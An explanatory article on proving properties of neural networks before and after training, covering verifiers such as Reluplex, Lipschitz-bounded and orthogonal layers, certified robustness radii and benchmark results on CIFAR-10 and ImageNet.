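# Proving Properties of Machine-Learning Models Before and After Training

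## What does it mean to prove a property of a learned model?

A machine-learning model is a function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained model may sort images, estimate a distance or advise a pilot. Engineers usually judge it by running it on examples that they kept out of training. That evidence is often too weak for a component of an aircraft or a train, so researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a model has a stated property, for instance that small changes to its input never change its answer.

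There are two ways to prove a property of a learned model. One can design the model so that every version training might produce has the property (a priori provability), or train it first and examine the finished model (a posteriori provability). The terms come from *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on what it would take to certify systems that contain learned components. Its contributors came from firms such as Airbus, Renault and Thales and worked within DEEL, a French and Canadian research project.

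### Networks and properties

Most of the work concerns neural networks. A network passes its input, a list of numbers, through layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called an activation function. Without activation functions, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear map. The most common activation function in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into 0, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. If V holds the values of one layer, W the next layer's weights and B its biases, then the next layer's values are ReLU(WV + B).

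Once training stops, W and B are constants and the network is an ordinary function that one could write out in full. Here is a very small one:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

The network f has one input, two hidden nodes and one output. The weights into the hidden nodes are both 1, their biases are 0 and −1, and the weights out of them are 2 and −1. Suppose someone fitted f to data on how a vehicle's stopping distance grows with its load. They would want f to be monotone, meaning a larger input never gives a smaller output.

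That wish is a property, which here means a mathematical statement about inputs and outputs that is either true or false of the model. It says that for all x and x′ in [0, 2], if x ≤ x′ then f(x) ≤ f(x′). Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes the traditional aim of verification as proving universally quantified statements, meaning "for all" statements like this one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives a simpler form that many safety properties take: if x is in a set of inputs D_in, then f(x) is in a set of outputs D_out. For an image classifier, D_in might contain every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph's by at most ε, and D_out every list of scores in which the correct class has the highest score.

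That last property is local, since it concerns the surroundings of one given input. A global property concerns the whole input domain. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied both kinds on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes, that together replace a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes. Each network takes in the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The paper tested how far every coordinate could move from each of five arbitrary inputs without changing the advice. For one input, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05. These local results apply only around the five inputs tested.

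For a global version of robustness, Katz and colleagues required that any two nearby inputs get nearly equal scores. They could not require the same label, because a classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary somewhere, with points just on either side of it. To check the property they had to place two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLU nodes, and they succeeded only on small networks. Monotonicity also compares two runs of one function. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a given model. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the standard format for posing problems to verifiers could not express properties that compare two runs until its second version came out that year.

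A property can also cover a region of inputs larger than a single point's neighbourhood but smaller than the whole domain. For example, one ACAS Xu requirement was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks on which they tried it.

### Why passing tests is not enough

Suppose a tester runs f at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, and the outputs rise steadily from 0 to 3. Three more hidden nodes can subtract a narrow spike from f, so that the new function drops from 1.48 at x = 0.74 to 0.5 at x = 0.75 and equals f again by x = 0.76. The new function is badly non-monotone, but it passes all 21 tests because its outputs at those points are the same as f's.

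A finer grid would catch that particular spike, though not a narrower one, and with many inputs even a coarse grid has too many points to test. Dijkstra (1970) made the same argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* about a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of these multiplications while in use, but its users need every one to be right because they cannot know which ones they will ask for. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none, and that anyone who wants more assurance must reason from the circuit's internal structure.

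Testing is, if anything, less adequate for learned models. Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of the code their tests have run. This measure is less useful for a neural network because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, most inputs run the same code and the behaviour depends on the weights. An earlier effort to certify the collision-avoidance system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to rule out faults in networks whose inputs vary continuously.

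Failing to find a counterexample, even after a hard search, does not prove a property either. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify certain inputs while classifying nearly all the surrounding inputs correctly. The networks contain 206 planted counterexamples that the usual search methods, which follow the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, fail to find. These networks are artificial, and ordinary training may rarely produce counterexamples that are so well hidden.

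Tests can still disprove a property, because a single input that violates it is enough. For one ACAS Xu network, the verifier found an input where the network's advice violated the requirement and disagreed with the lookup table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

### Sound and complete

A verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of a model, is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls soundness and completeness the most important features for classifying verification methods from a safety point of view.

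The small function f shows how a sound verifier can fail to prove a true property. Wherever f has a slope, the slope equals 2s − t, where s and t are the slopes of the two ReLUs, each either 0 or 1. A crude verifier that ignores the input range and lets s and t take any values between 0 and 1 finds that the slope lies between −1 and 2. This interval contains every true slope, so the verifier can never overlook a decrease and is therefore sound. But the interval also contains negative numbers, so the verifier cannot prove that f is monotone, even though it is. A larger, simpler set that contains every value the network can take is called a relaxation. *FAME* (2026) describes the resulting "don't know" answer as a drawback of methods that compute with enclosing sets.

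No fully automatic verifier can be both sound and complete for computer programs in general. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that by Rice's theorem a tool must give up full automation, handle only some programs, or sometimes fail on a correct one. ReLU networks are a narrow enough class that a verifier can be both sound and complete, because each network consists of finitely many linear pieces, which a program can in principle check one by one. But a network with n ReLU nodes may have 2^n combinations of active and inactive nodes, and Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their verifier proved one ACAS Xu property for 41 networks, after about four and a half days of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

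A sound verification algorithm can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. At the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported every instance in one set of image-recognition problems as proved, and no other tool could show otherwise. The organisers later traced the result to a fault in how Marabou used an external solver. Using their planted counterexamples, Zhou and colleagues found further bugs in Marabou and in two other leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Because of this risk, the competition penalises errors heavily. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the offending input, because the true answer is generally unknown in advance but anyone can check that input by running the network on it. Even bug-free code may be sound only for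 exact real-number arithmetic, an idealisation that Urban and Miné ask tool-makers to state openly.

### The two situations

Delseny and colleagues define the provability of a machine-learning algorithm as the extent to which one can mathematically guarantee a set of its properties. A larger set means a higher degree of provability. They allow guarantees from any branch of mathematics, so a program's exhaustive calculation counts as a proof, as does a chain of logical deductions on paper.

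In the a priori situation, also called provability by design, the designer turns the desired property P into a constraint C on the model. Proving P then has two parts. The first, transfer, is the theorem that any model meeting the constraint has the property, so C(θ) implies P(θ) for all possible weights θ. The second, compliance, is the fact that the model as built meets the constraint, so C(θ*) is true of its actual weights θ*. The theorem doesn't involve training data, so it needs to be proved only once and still holds however often the model is retrained. Compliance concerns a particular model, but it is usually much easier to check than P itself.

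In the a posteriori situation, one verifies P(θ*) directly, once training has fixed θ*. The proof covers only that model, so any further training requires a new proof. The white paper adds that a posteriori methods may still rest on assumptions about the model, such as its architecture, size or activation function. Katz and colleagues' method, for example, depends on ReLU having two linear pieces. This assumption makes the check feasible but, unlike a design constraint, does not make the property true, since many ReLU networks are neither monotone nor robust.

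The function f shows the difference in miniature. To prove monotonicity a priori, one could require every weight to be nonnegative while leaving the biases free. Transfer then takes a line: ReLU never decreases, and adding nondecreasing functions, multiplying them by nonnegative numbers or feeding one into another gives a nondecreasing function again. Compliance is a matter of reading off signs. And f fails it, because one of its output weights is −1. (No other choice of nonnegative weights would give the same function, since such a ReLU network can only bend upwards and f bends downwards at 1.)

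Between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is inactive, so f(x) = 2x, with slope 2. Between 1 and 2, both are active, so f(x) = 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, with slope 1. The pieces meet at x = 1, where both equal 2. Since both slopes are positive, this proves that f never decreases on [0, 2].

So the constraint is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. It gives a one-line proof for an infinite family of networks, but excludes some monotone networks, including f. The slope check accepts f and rejects the function with the spike, whose slope just after 0.74 is −98. However, it has to check every piece. There are only two here, but a network with 300 ReLU nodes has up to 2^300 on-off patterns to consider, so a posteriori proof needs cleverer algorithms.

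Here, "a priori" and "a posteriori" mean before and after training. Philosophers call knowledge a priori when it does not depend on experience, and in that sense both proofs about f are a priori, because they are mathematics. Computer science has long used the terms in the before-and-after sense. In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Dijkstra contrasted establishing the correctness of a given program a posteriori with deriving "a priori correct programs" from their specification.

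### Early examples, and one odd one out

On the a priori side, the white paper first covers Gaussian processes, statistical models in which the user determines how smooth the fitted function will be by choosing a covariance function in advance. It then covers monotone networks, including work by Malgouyres and colleagues in which the model of a monotone quantity is guaranteed by design to overestimate, which is useful where an underestimate would be dangerous. It also covers networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If that constant is small, a small change in the input can change the output only slightly.

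The Lipschitz case also shows that the two situations classify proofs rather than properties. One can build the bound into the layers or estimate an upper bound on the constant after training, and the white paper mentions both. It also lists adding a penalty to the training objective as a way to enforce regularity. A penalty only discourages large constants, so compliance remains unproved unless somebody bounds the constant of the trained network.

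Abstract interpretation and Reluplex are examples of a posteriori methods, which prove properties of a model after training. Abstract interpretation pushes a whole set of inputs through the network at once and can prove, for example, that brightening some pixels of a given image leaves its label unchanged. Reluplex can handle larger regions of the input space.

The white paper also classifies generalization bounds, which limit how often a trained model will err on new data, as a posteriori provability. Its example is a theorem from *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017). Suppose n training examples are drawn independently from some distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over that draw, the network's chance of misclassifying a new example from the same distribution is at most the sum of two quantities. The first is the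 share of training examples that the network gets wrong, or gets right by a margin of at most γ. The second grows with a measure of the weights related to the Lipschitz constant, and shrinks as γ and n grow. The classification makes sense in that evaluating the bound requires the trained weights. *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2018) calls such bounds a posteriori for the same reason, borrowing the term from numerical analysis, where an a posteriori error estimate depends on the computed solution.

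But the theorem bounds an average, whereas "f never decreases" is a claim about every input. A guaranteed error rate of 0.1% would allow about a thousand mistakes in a million inputs, without showing where they are. Images with a carefully computed disturbance hardly ever occur in the distribution that supplied the training data, so a network could misclassify a disturbed version of every photograph in its test set with almost no effect on the bound. The guarantee also does not apply if the data in use come from another distribution, and it allows a probability δ that the training sample was too unusual for the bound to hold. In practice, the bounds have often been too loose to be useful. E and colleagues cite calculations for real two-layer networks in which the best of several such bounds was on the order of 100,000, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

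Generalization bounds address whether a model's answers are right, which proofs of robustness or monotonicity do not. For example, it is easy to prove that a classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust at every radius. For a model meant for the real world, Wing suggests that it is reasonable to quantify over only the data distributions that the world actually produces.

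## How does a design constraint become a proof?

To prove before training that small input changes will never alter a classifier's answer, designers limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. The proof has the same two parts as the proof for monotonicity, transfer and compliance.

### From the constraint to the property

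Let F be a network that gives every class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. Measure changes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, written ‖·‖. If F has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then for every input x and every change δ

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

Suppose class y has the highest score at x, and call its lead over the runner-up the margin, M. Before another class can overtake y, the gap between them has to shrink by at least M. The smallest movement of the scores that achieves this lowers y's score by M/2, raises the rival's by M/2 and leaves the rest alone. Its length is √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2. But a change δ in the input moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖, so the answer stays the same whenever L‖δ‖ < M/√2, that is, whenever

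‖δ‖ < M / (L√2).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this result and used it to certify image classifiers. With L = 1, a margin of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.9/1.414, or about 0.64. A radius of 36/255, which many benchmarks use, requires a margin of about 0.20.

These radii are small. Colour values on the benchmarks run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so changing one value of one pixel by 36 steps moves the image a distance of 36/255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and brightening all of them by one step moves it √3072/255, or about 55/255. A certificate at 36/255 therefore covers a conspicuous change to one pixel but not an invisible brightening of the whole image.

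The radius depends on the margin at the input, which one ordinary run of the network provides. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, therefore describes certification as requiring a single forward pass. A verifier does not have to search the network's on-off patterns.

### Holding every layer to 1

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so designers work with an upper bound. If one layer magnifies changes by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together magnify them by at most L₁L₂. The product of all the layers' constants therefore bounds the network's constant. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues point out in *Parseval Networks* (2017) that the network's constant can grow exponentially with depth. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 give a bound of about a million, and the certified radius is divided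 by that number. The usual remedy is to hold every layer's constant to 1, so the product is 1 at any depth.

Biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant, because they cancel when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU already has a constant of 1 (though other activation functions often work better in these networks). That leaves the weight matrices. The constant of x ↦ Wx is the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector.

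Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value satisfies the constraint, but it can make the bound very loose. Suppose that one layer keeps the first of two coordinates and shrinks the second to a tenth, and that the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 1, so the bound, which is their product, is also 1. But together the layers shrink everything to a tenth, so the true constant is 0.1 and the certified radius is ten times smaller than it could be. Small singular values also weaken the gradients that training uses to adjust the earlier layers, which is why *LipSSD* (2026), a design for object detectors, keeps all singular values close to 1.

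A matrix whose singular values are all 1 is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and I is the identity matrix. It preserves the length of every vector, since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖². Most 1-Lipschitz networks use matrices that are orthogonal or nearly so. Designers have imposed this constraint through the training loss, the formula that produces the weights, and the training algorithm.

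Parseval networks take the first route. Cisse and colleagues add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Minimising it fully after every training step would be too slow, so they take only one step towards the minimum:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This turns each singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.01, a singular value of 1.1 falls only to about 1.098, and the next step on the classification loss may raise it again. Cisse and colleagues found that their networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones while matching the best accuracy of the time on unaltered images. But their matrices are only approximately orthogonal, and the layers' constants multiply. If each of fifty layers has a constant of 1.01, the product is 1.64, so assuming L = 1 could overstate the certified radius by 64%. As with any penalty, a proof still requires a bound on the constants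 of the finished matrices.

### Weights that cannot break the constraint

The second route is reparameterization. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ maps every θ to a matrix that satisfies the constraint. The optimizer can therefore run as usual, without a penalty term.

The Cayley map is a good example. Let A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning Aᵀ = −A. Then set

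W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. If (I + A)x = 0, then xᵀx + xᵀAx = 0, and xᵀAx is zero for every skew-symmetric A, so x must be zero. Transposing W swaps the signs and the order, which gives Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Therefore

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors commute, since both products equal I − A². Swapping them makes the factors cancel, so WᵀW = I. For example, let θ have rows (3, 0) and (0.5, 7). Then A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and does not depend on the 3 or the 7. The resulting W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each row has length 1 and the two are perpendicular, so W is a rotation.

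The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is also orthogonal, because its transpose, exp(−A), is its inverse.

Other maps trade exact orthogonality for speed, or restrict the kind of orthogonal matrix. Almost-Orthogonal Layers (AOL) rescale the columns of θ just enough to guarantee that no singular value exceeds 1. SDP-based Lipschitz Layers (SLL) use a similar rescaling inside a layer that includes its own activation function and adds the result to its input. The Block Reflector Orthogonal (BRO) layer comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. It takes a tall matrix V, whose columns must be linearly independent, and sets

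W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects vectors onto the space that V's columns span. It is symmetric, and projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P and WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I. W is a reflection that reverses the directions in that space and leaves the perpendicular ones unchanged. A single BRO layer cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. W is always symmetric, so it cannot equal the rotation above, but the product of two reflections can. Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of BRO layers do about as well as networks of less restricted layers.

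Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. Orthogonalizing the kernel does not make the whole convolution orthogonal, so BRO and Cayley layers use a Fourier transform. It turns a convolution that wraps around at the edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and the layer applies its map to each of these matrices.

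An implementation may not satisfy the constraint its formula guarantees. Skew Orthogonal Convolutions (SOC) cut off the exponential series after a few terms, and LOT approximates a matrix square root by iteration. Lai and colleagues report that a LOT layer with a standard random initialization was not orthogonal, even in 64-bit precision. Coding mistakes can also break the constraint. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of 1-Lipschitz layers from the DEEL project, with tests that measure each layer's singular values. The tests showed that the original code for a published activation function lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. Ten such functions in a network would raise the bound from 1 to 32, and the transfer theorem, though still correct, would not apply to that network.

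Constraining a layer can slow it only slightly. Boissin and colleagues report that their constrained convolutions were about 10% slower on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Training along the orthogonal matrices

The third route changes the training algorithm so that each update keeps the weight matrix W orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used it to build 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. An ordinary training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from W, which generally destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt instead replaces W with W·exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Because Δ is skew-symmetric, exp(Δ) is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the new W is too.

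Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would take a lot of computation. But large networks train in small steps, so a few terms of the series are nearly enough, and for the smallest steps LipNeXt uses only I + Δ + Δ²/2. With the other terms dropped, a step of that size can stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors would still accumulate over a long training run, so at the end of each pass through the training data, the algorithm replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

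This method works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt uses no convolutions, and no attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, it shifts some of the channels, the separate grids of values that make up a layer, by one pixel up, down, left or right. A shift that wraps around at the edges only rearranges values, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. Without the shifts, LipNeXt's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

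### Why a valid certificate can be useless

A network can easily satisfy the constraint without gaining anything. Dividing each weight matrix of a trained ReLU network by its largest singular value, and scaling the biases to match, gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, the new scores are the old ones divided by a constant, so the network gives the same answers. The certified radii are also the same, since the margins shrink by the same factor as the bound. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, make the same observation about temperature scaling, a common way to correct a classifier's stated confidence by dividing its scores by a number after training. It can improve the confidence figures but leaves every certified radius unchanged.

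For an ordinary network those radii are usually tiny. In a small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained without regard to its Lipschitz constant, the product of the layers' constants was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. A tighter bound would enlarge the radii only to a limited extent, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the decision boundary away from the data. In a CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, a standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on one photograph, yet a change of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph.

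Training therefore has to enlarge the margins while the constraint limits L. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this by choosing a target radius c and adding √2·L·c to the score of every wrong class before they compute the loss. The correct class then scores highest only if its original lead was more than √2·L·c, which is the margin that a certified radius of c requires. For c = 36/255 and L = 1, the added amount is the 0.20 calculated earlier. If c is set too high, the network with the lowest loss is one that gives every image the same scores.

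Later losses divide the scores by a temperature t before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the correct class scores 0.2 higher than each of nine others. With t = 1, it gets a probability of only 12%, so the loss still rewards a larger margin. With t = 0.05, it gets 86%, and images that the network still gets wrong have the most influence on training. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy.

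Margins cannot grow without limit, because the certified regions around two images with different answers cannot overlap, so their radii add up to no more than the distance between the images. Lai and colleagues argue more generally, from statistical learning theory, that a small Lipschitz constant limits how flexibly a network can fit its data, so training for large margins on every image at once is bound to fail on some. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the usual term by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after the handicap and temperature are applied. The factor falls towards zero as p approaches 1, which frees capacity for images with small margins. In their experiments, the median certified radius rose from 0.258 with the ordinary loss to 0.284 with logit annealing. LipNeXt uses a different loss, EMMA, which adjusts the handicap to whichever rival class is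 close.

### What these networks achieve

The standard measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some stated size. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Attacking the network gives an upper bound, because an attack may miss a harmful change. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report, with accuracies in percent. BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers.

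| Network | Parameters | Generated images in training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
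| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, LipNeXt has the best figures except at the largest radius, where the older AOL network leads with 49.0%. AOL gives up ordinary accuracy to achieve this, reaching only 71.6%. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset, so they added images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

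Those extra images made more difference than the choice of architecture. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points, from 42.5% to 54.5%, while the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by only 1.3 points when both have generated images. But the benefit diminishes as the training set grows. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

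On ImageNet, the LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6% certified accuracy without generated images and 40.7% with two million of them. LipNeXt used no generated images, so it leads by 3.6 points on equal data. It leads BRONet with generated images, the best earlier result in the comparison, by only half a point and has more than twenty times as many parameters.

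LipNeXt's advantage looks larger at radius 1, where it certified 22.4% of the test images against 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network. But LiResNet had only 51 million parameters, and the comparison has no BRONet result at that radius. Larger networks do seem to do better. In a smaller experiment with 400 ImageNet categories, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

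### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model on ImageNet for each radius, so the 57.0% and the 22.4% come from different models. The model for radius 1 has an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the model for 36/255. Its guarantee is about seven times as wide, but it classifies over a quarter fewer images correctly. Even 57.0% is low for ImageNet, where unconstrained classifiers passed 80% years ago.

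The rescaling argument shows that a classifier with a bound of 1 can still be accurate. Requiring large margins reduces accuracy, and so does training under the constraint. The training loss depends on the absolute size of the scores, so the chosen L affects what the network learns, even though dividing the scores by a constant after training does not change the predicted classes. Chiron and colleagues found that a network trained with L = 1 was much less accurate than one trained with L = 32. Lowering L generally makes a network more robust but less accurate.

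Designers have usually set this trade-off by hand. LiST, published in July 2026, sets it automatically. After each pass through the training data, it uses held-out images to find the temperature T that would best correct the network's confidence, then replaces L with L/T. T is above 1 when the network is overconfident, which tightens the constraint, and below 1 when it is underconfident, which loosens it. Runs that started from four different values of L settled on the same value. The resulting network's confidence is about right without later correction. This is a reasonable way to choose a default, but it doesn't establish how much robustness an application needs.

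### Other tasks, and wrong answers

The same inequality can certify more than a single label. LipSSD applies 1-Lipschitz layers to object detection, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies them to networks that label every pixel. Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own radius. An input change of size ε changes all the scores together by at most Lε, so it cannot change every pixel's scores by that full amount at once. To bound the number of labels that could change, one counts how many squared radii can be added, smallest first, before the total exceeds ε². With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 and ε = 0.5, the first two squares add up to exactly ε² = 0.25, so at most two of the three labels can change.

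This count is fast but pessimistic, because the worst movement of the scores may not correspond to any real change in the image. Massena and colleagues certify street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under a tenth of a second. They found their method about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

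These calculations give a radius of zero to any pixel the network has mislabelled, and certified robust accuracy likewise counts only correct answers. Both conventions need the true labels, which are available for a test set but not when the system is in use. In use, the formula gives a radius for whatever answer the network produces. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign with a margin of 0.9 and L = 1, the theorem guarantees that every image within a distance of about 0.64 gets the same wrong label. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A wide margin may be some evidence that the answer is right, but the largest LipNeXt model still misclassifies 43% of undisturbed ImageNet test images, and its Lipschitz constant cannot be used to prove which ones.

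## Which architectures and activation functions can carry a built-in property?

In the opening section, requiring nonnegative weights excluded the function f even though f is monotone. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of each layer can likewise exclude functions whose own constant is within the limit. Some of the accuracy that 1-Lipschitz networks lose may therefore be due to their design rather than to robustness itself.

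Robustness itself does not rule out much larger radii than those in the CIFAR-10 results above. For training data in which any two examples with different labels are more than c apart, *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) constructs a function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c that labels every example correctly and keeps the label the same up to a distance of c/2. About 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away from the nearest image of another class, so some function is robust on those images at a radius of about 2.29. The largest radius in the results above is 108/255, or about 0.42.

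The constructed function only memorises its examples and would probably do badly on new ones. But when Huster and colleagues trained small networks with a Lipschitz penalty, the certificates were about as weak on training images as on test images, and extra capacity hardly helped. This suggests that the networks could not express the required functions.

### The absolute value function

The function |x| has slope −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

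|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which has length √2·|x|, so the layer's norm is √2. The second layer has weights (1, 1), so its norm is also √2. The layerwise bound is therefore 2, twice the true constant. It allows for a change passing through both hidden nodes at full strength, but the two are never active together.

Dividing both layers by √2 brings each layer's norm down to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2. Its margins and certified radii are half as large. No other network with a single hidden layer does better under this constraint. Each hidden node bends the graph at one point, changing the slope there by the product of the node's incoming and outgoing weights. If both lists of weights have length at most 1, the sizes of these products add up to at most 1, but the slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero.

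The gap between the true Lipschitz constant and the layerwise bound can grow exponentially with depth. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the tent function Z(x) = 1/2 − |x − 1/2| for x between 0 and 1. Z takes values between 0 and 1/2 and leaves numbers in that range unchanged, so applying it ten times gives the same result as applying it once. The true constant for ten copies is therefore still 1, but the layerwise bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

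Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network can compute |x| within the limit if one measures changes by the largest change in any coordinate. Under this measure, a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Their proof follows the network's slope along a straight line through the input space and adds the total amount by which the slope changes to the absolute slopes at the two far ends. For a linear function of slope 1, the sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Applying ReLU never increases this sum, and a weighted sum of functions increases it at most in proportion to the weights. A network with a layerwise bound of k therefore has a sum of at most 2k. For |x| the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and n turning points has a sum of 2n + 2 and needs a bound of at least n + 1, although its true constant, like that of |x|, is 1.

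Huster and colleagues extended the result to Euclidean distance by assuming that a matrix's Euclidean norm never exceeds its row-sum norm. The column (1, 1) is a counterexample, with a Euclidean norm of √2 and a row-sum norm of 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) covers the Euclidean case in another way. Its theorem applies to networks whose matrices have Euclidean norm at most 1 and whose activation function acts on each node separately, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

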